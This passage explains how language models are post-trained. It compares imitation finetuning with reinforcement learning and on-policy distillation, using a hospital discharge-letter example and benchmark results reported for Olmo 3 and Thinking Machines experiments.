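For some tasks, imitation should clearly work better. Suppose a hospital wants a small model that runs on its own computers and turns discharge letters into a table of diagnoses, drugs and doses. A strong model already does this correctly for 98% of letters. The small model almost never does, so a reward model would have very few good attempts to reward. Checking a table takes about as long as filling one in, because the checker has to reread the letter. The strong model's tables also meet the doctors' standard for what a correct table contains.

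The hospital could have the strong model process 50,000 letters and finetune the small model on the results. Doctors could use their 500 judgments to check a random sample of these results, which would measure the strong model's accuracy to within about 1 percentage point. If the strong model consistently made the same mistake, such as leaving out doses, the hospital could change its instructions and run it again. If the small model still made mistakes on long letters, the hospital could then try on-policy distillation.

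### Why finetuning usually comes first

Most developers can use both methods. They finetune first because reinforcement learning can only make an output more common if the policy sometimes produces it. If finetuning raises the success rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10, the share of batches of eight samples with at least one success rises from under 1% to 57%. Thinking Machines similarly argues that finetuning can teach the policy to write words it would never have tried, whereas on-policy distillation mostly changes how often the policy writes things it might already write.

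Most of the improvement also comes from the first examples. Sharma and colleagues found that finetuning on 10% of their prompts, about 4,600, worked nearly as well as using all of them. In Thinking Machines' maths experiment, scores kept rising with more data, but each further gain took many more examples than the last. Stopping early and switching to a method that grades the policy's own attempts is therefore often a better use of computing power.

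*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of fully open models, gives scores for each stage of such a pipeline. The developers finetuned a 32-billion-parameter model on about 2.3 million examples, mostly with reasoning written by other models. They then ran DPO, followed by reinforcement learning, mainly on tasks with checkable results:

| Test | After finetuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
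|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths (AIME 2025) | 66.2% | 70.7% | 72.5% |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 75.8% | 81.9% | 83.5% |
| Following precise instructions (IFEval) | 83.9% | 80.6% | 89.0% |
| Chat (AlpacaEval 2) | 69.1% | 78.6% | 74.2% |

Finetuning produced most of the model's improvement on these tests, and the later stages added 5 to 8 points. But DPO made the model worse at following precise instructions, and reinforcement learning undid part of DPO's improvement in chat. The developers found that reinforcement learning helped more after DPO than directly after finetuning.

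Finetuning can damage what a model learned earlier, so the model sometimes needs repair afterwards. Thinking Machines finetuned an assistant on a mix of company documents and general chat. The assistant's score on questions about the company rose from 18% to 36%, but its instruction-following score fell from 85% to 79%. On-policy distillation, with the original assistant as the teacher, then raised instruction-following to 83% and the company score to 41%. If finetuning on 50,000 plans makes the research group's policy worse at other tasks, the group could repair it the same way, without expert judgments.
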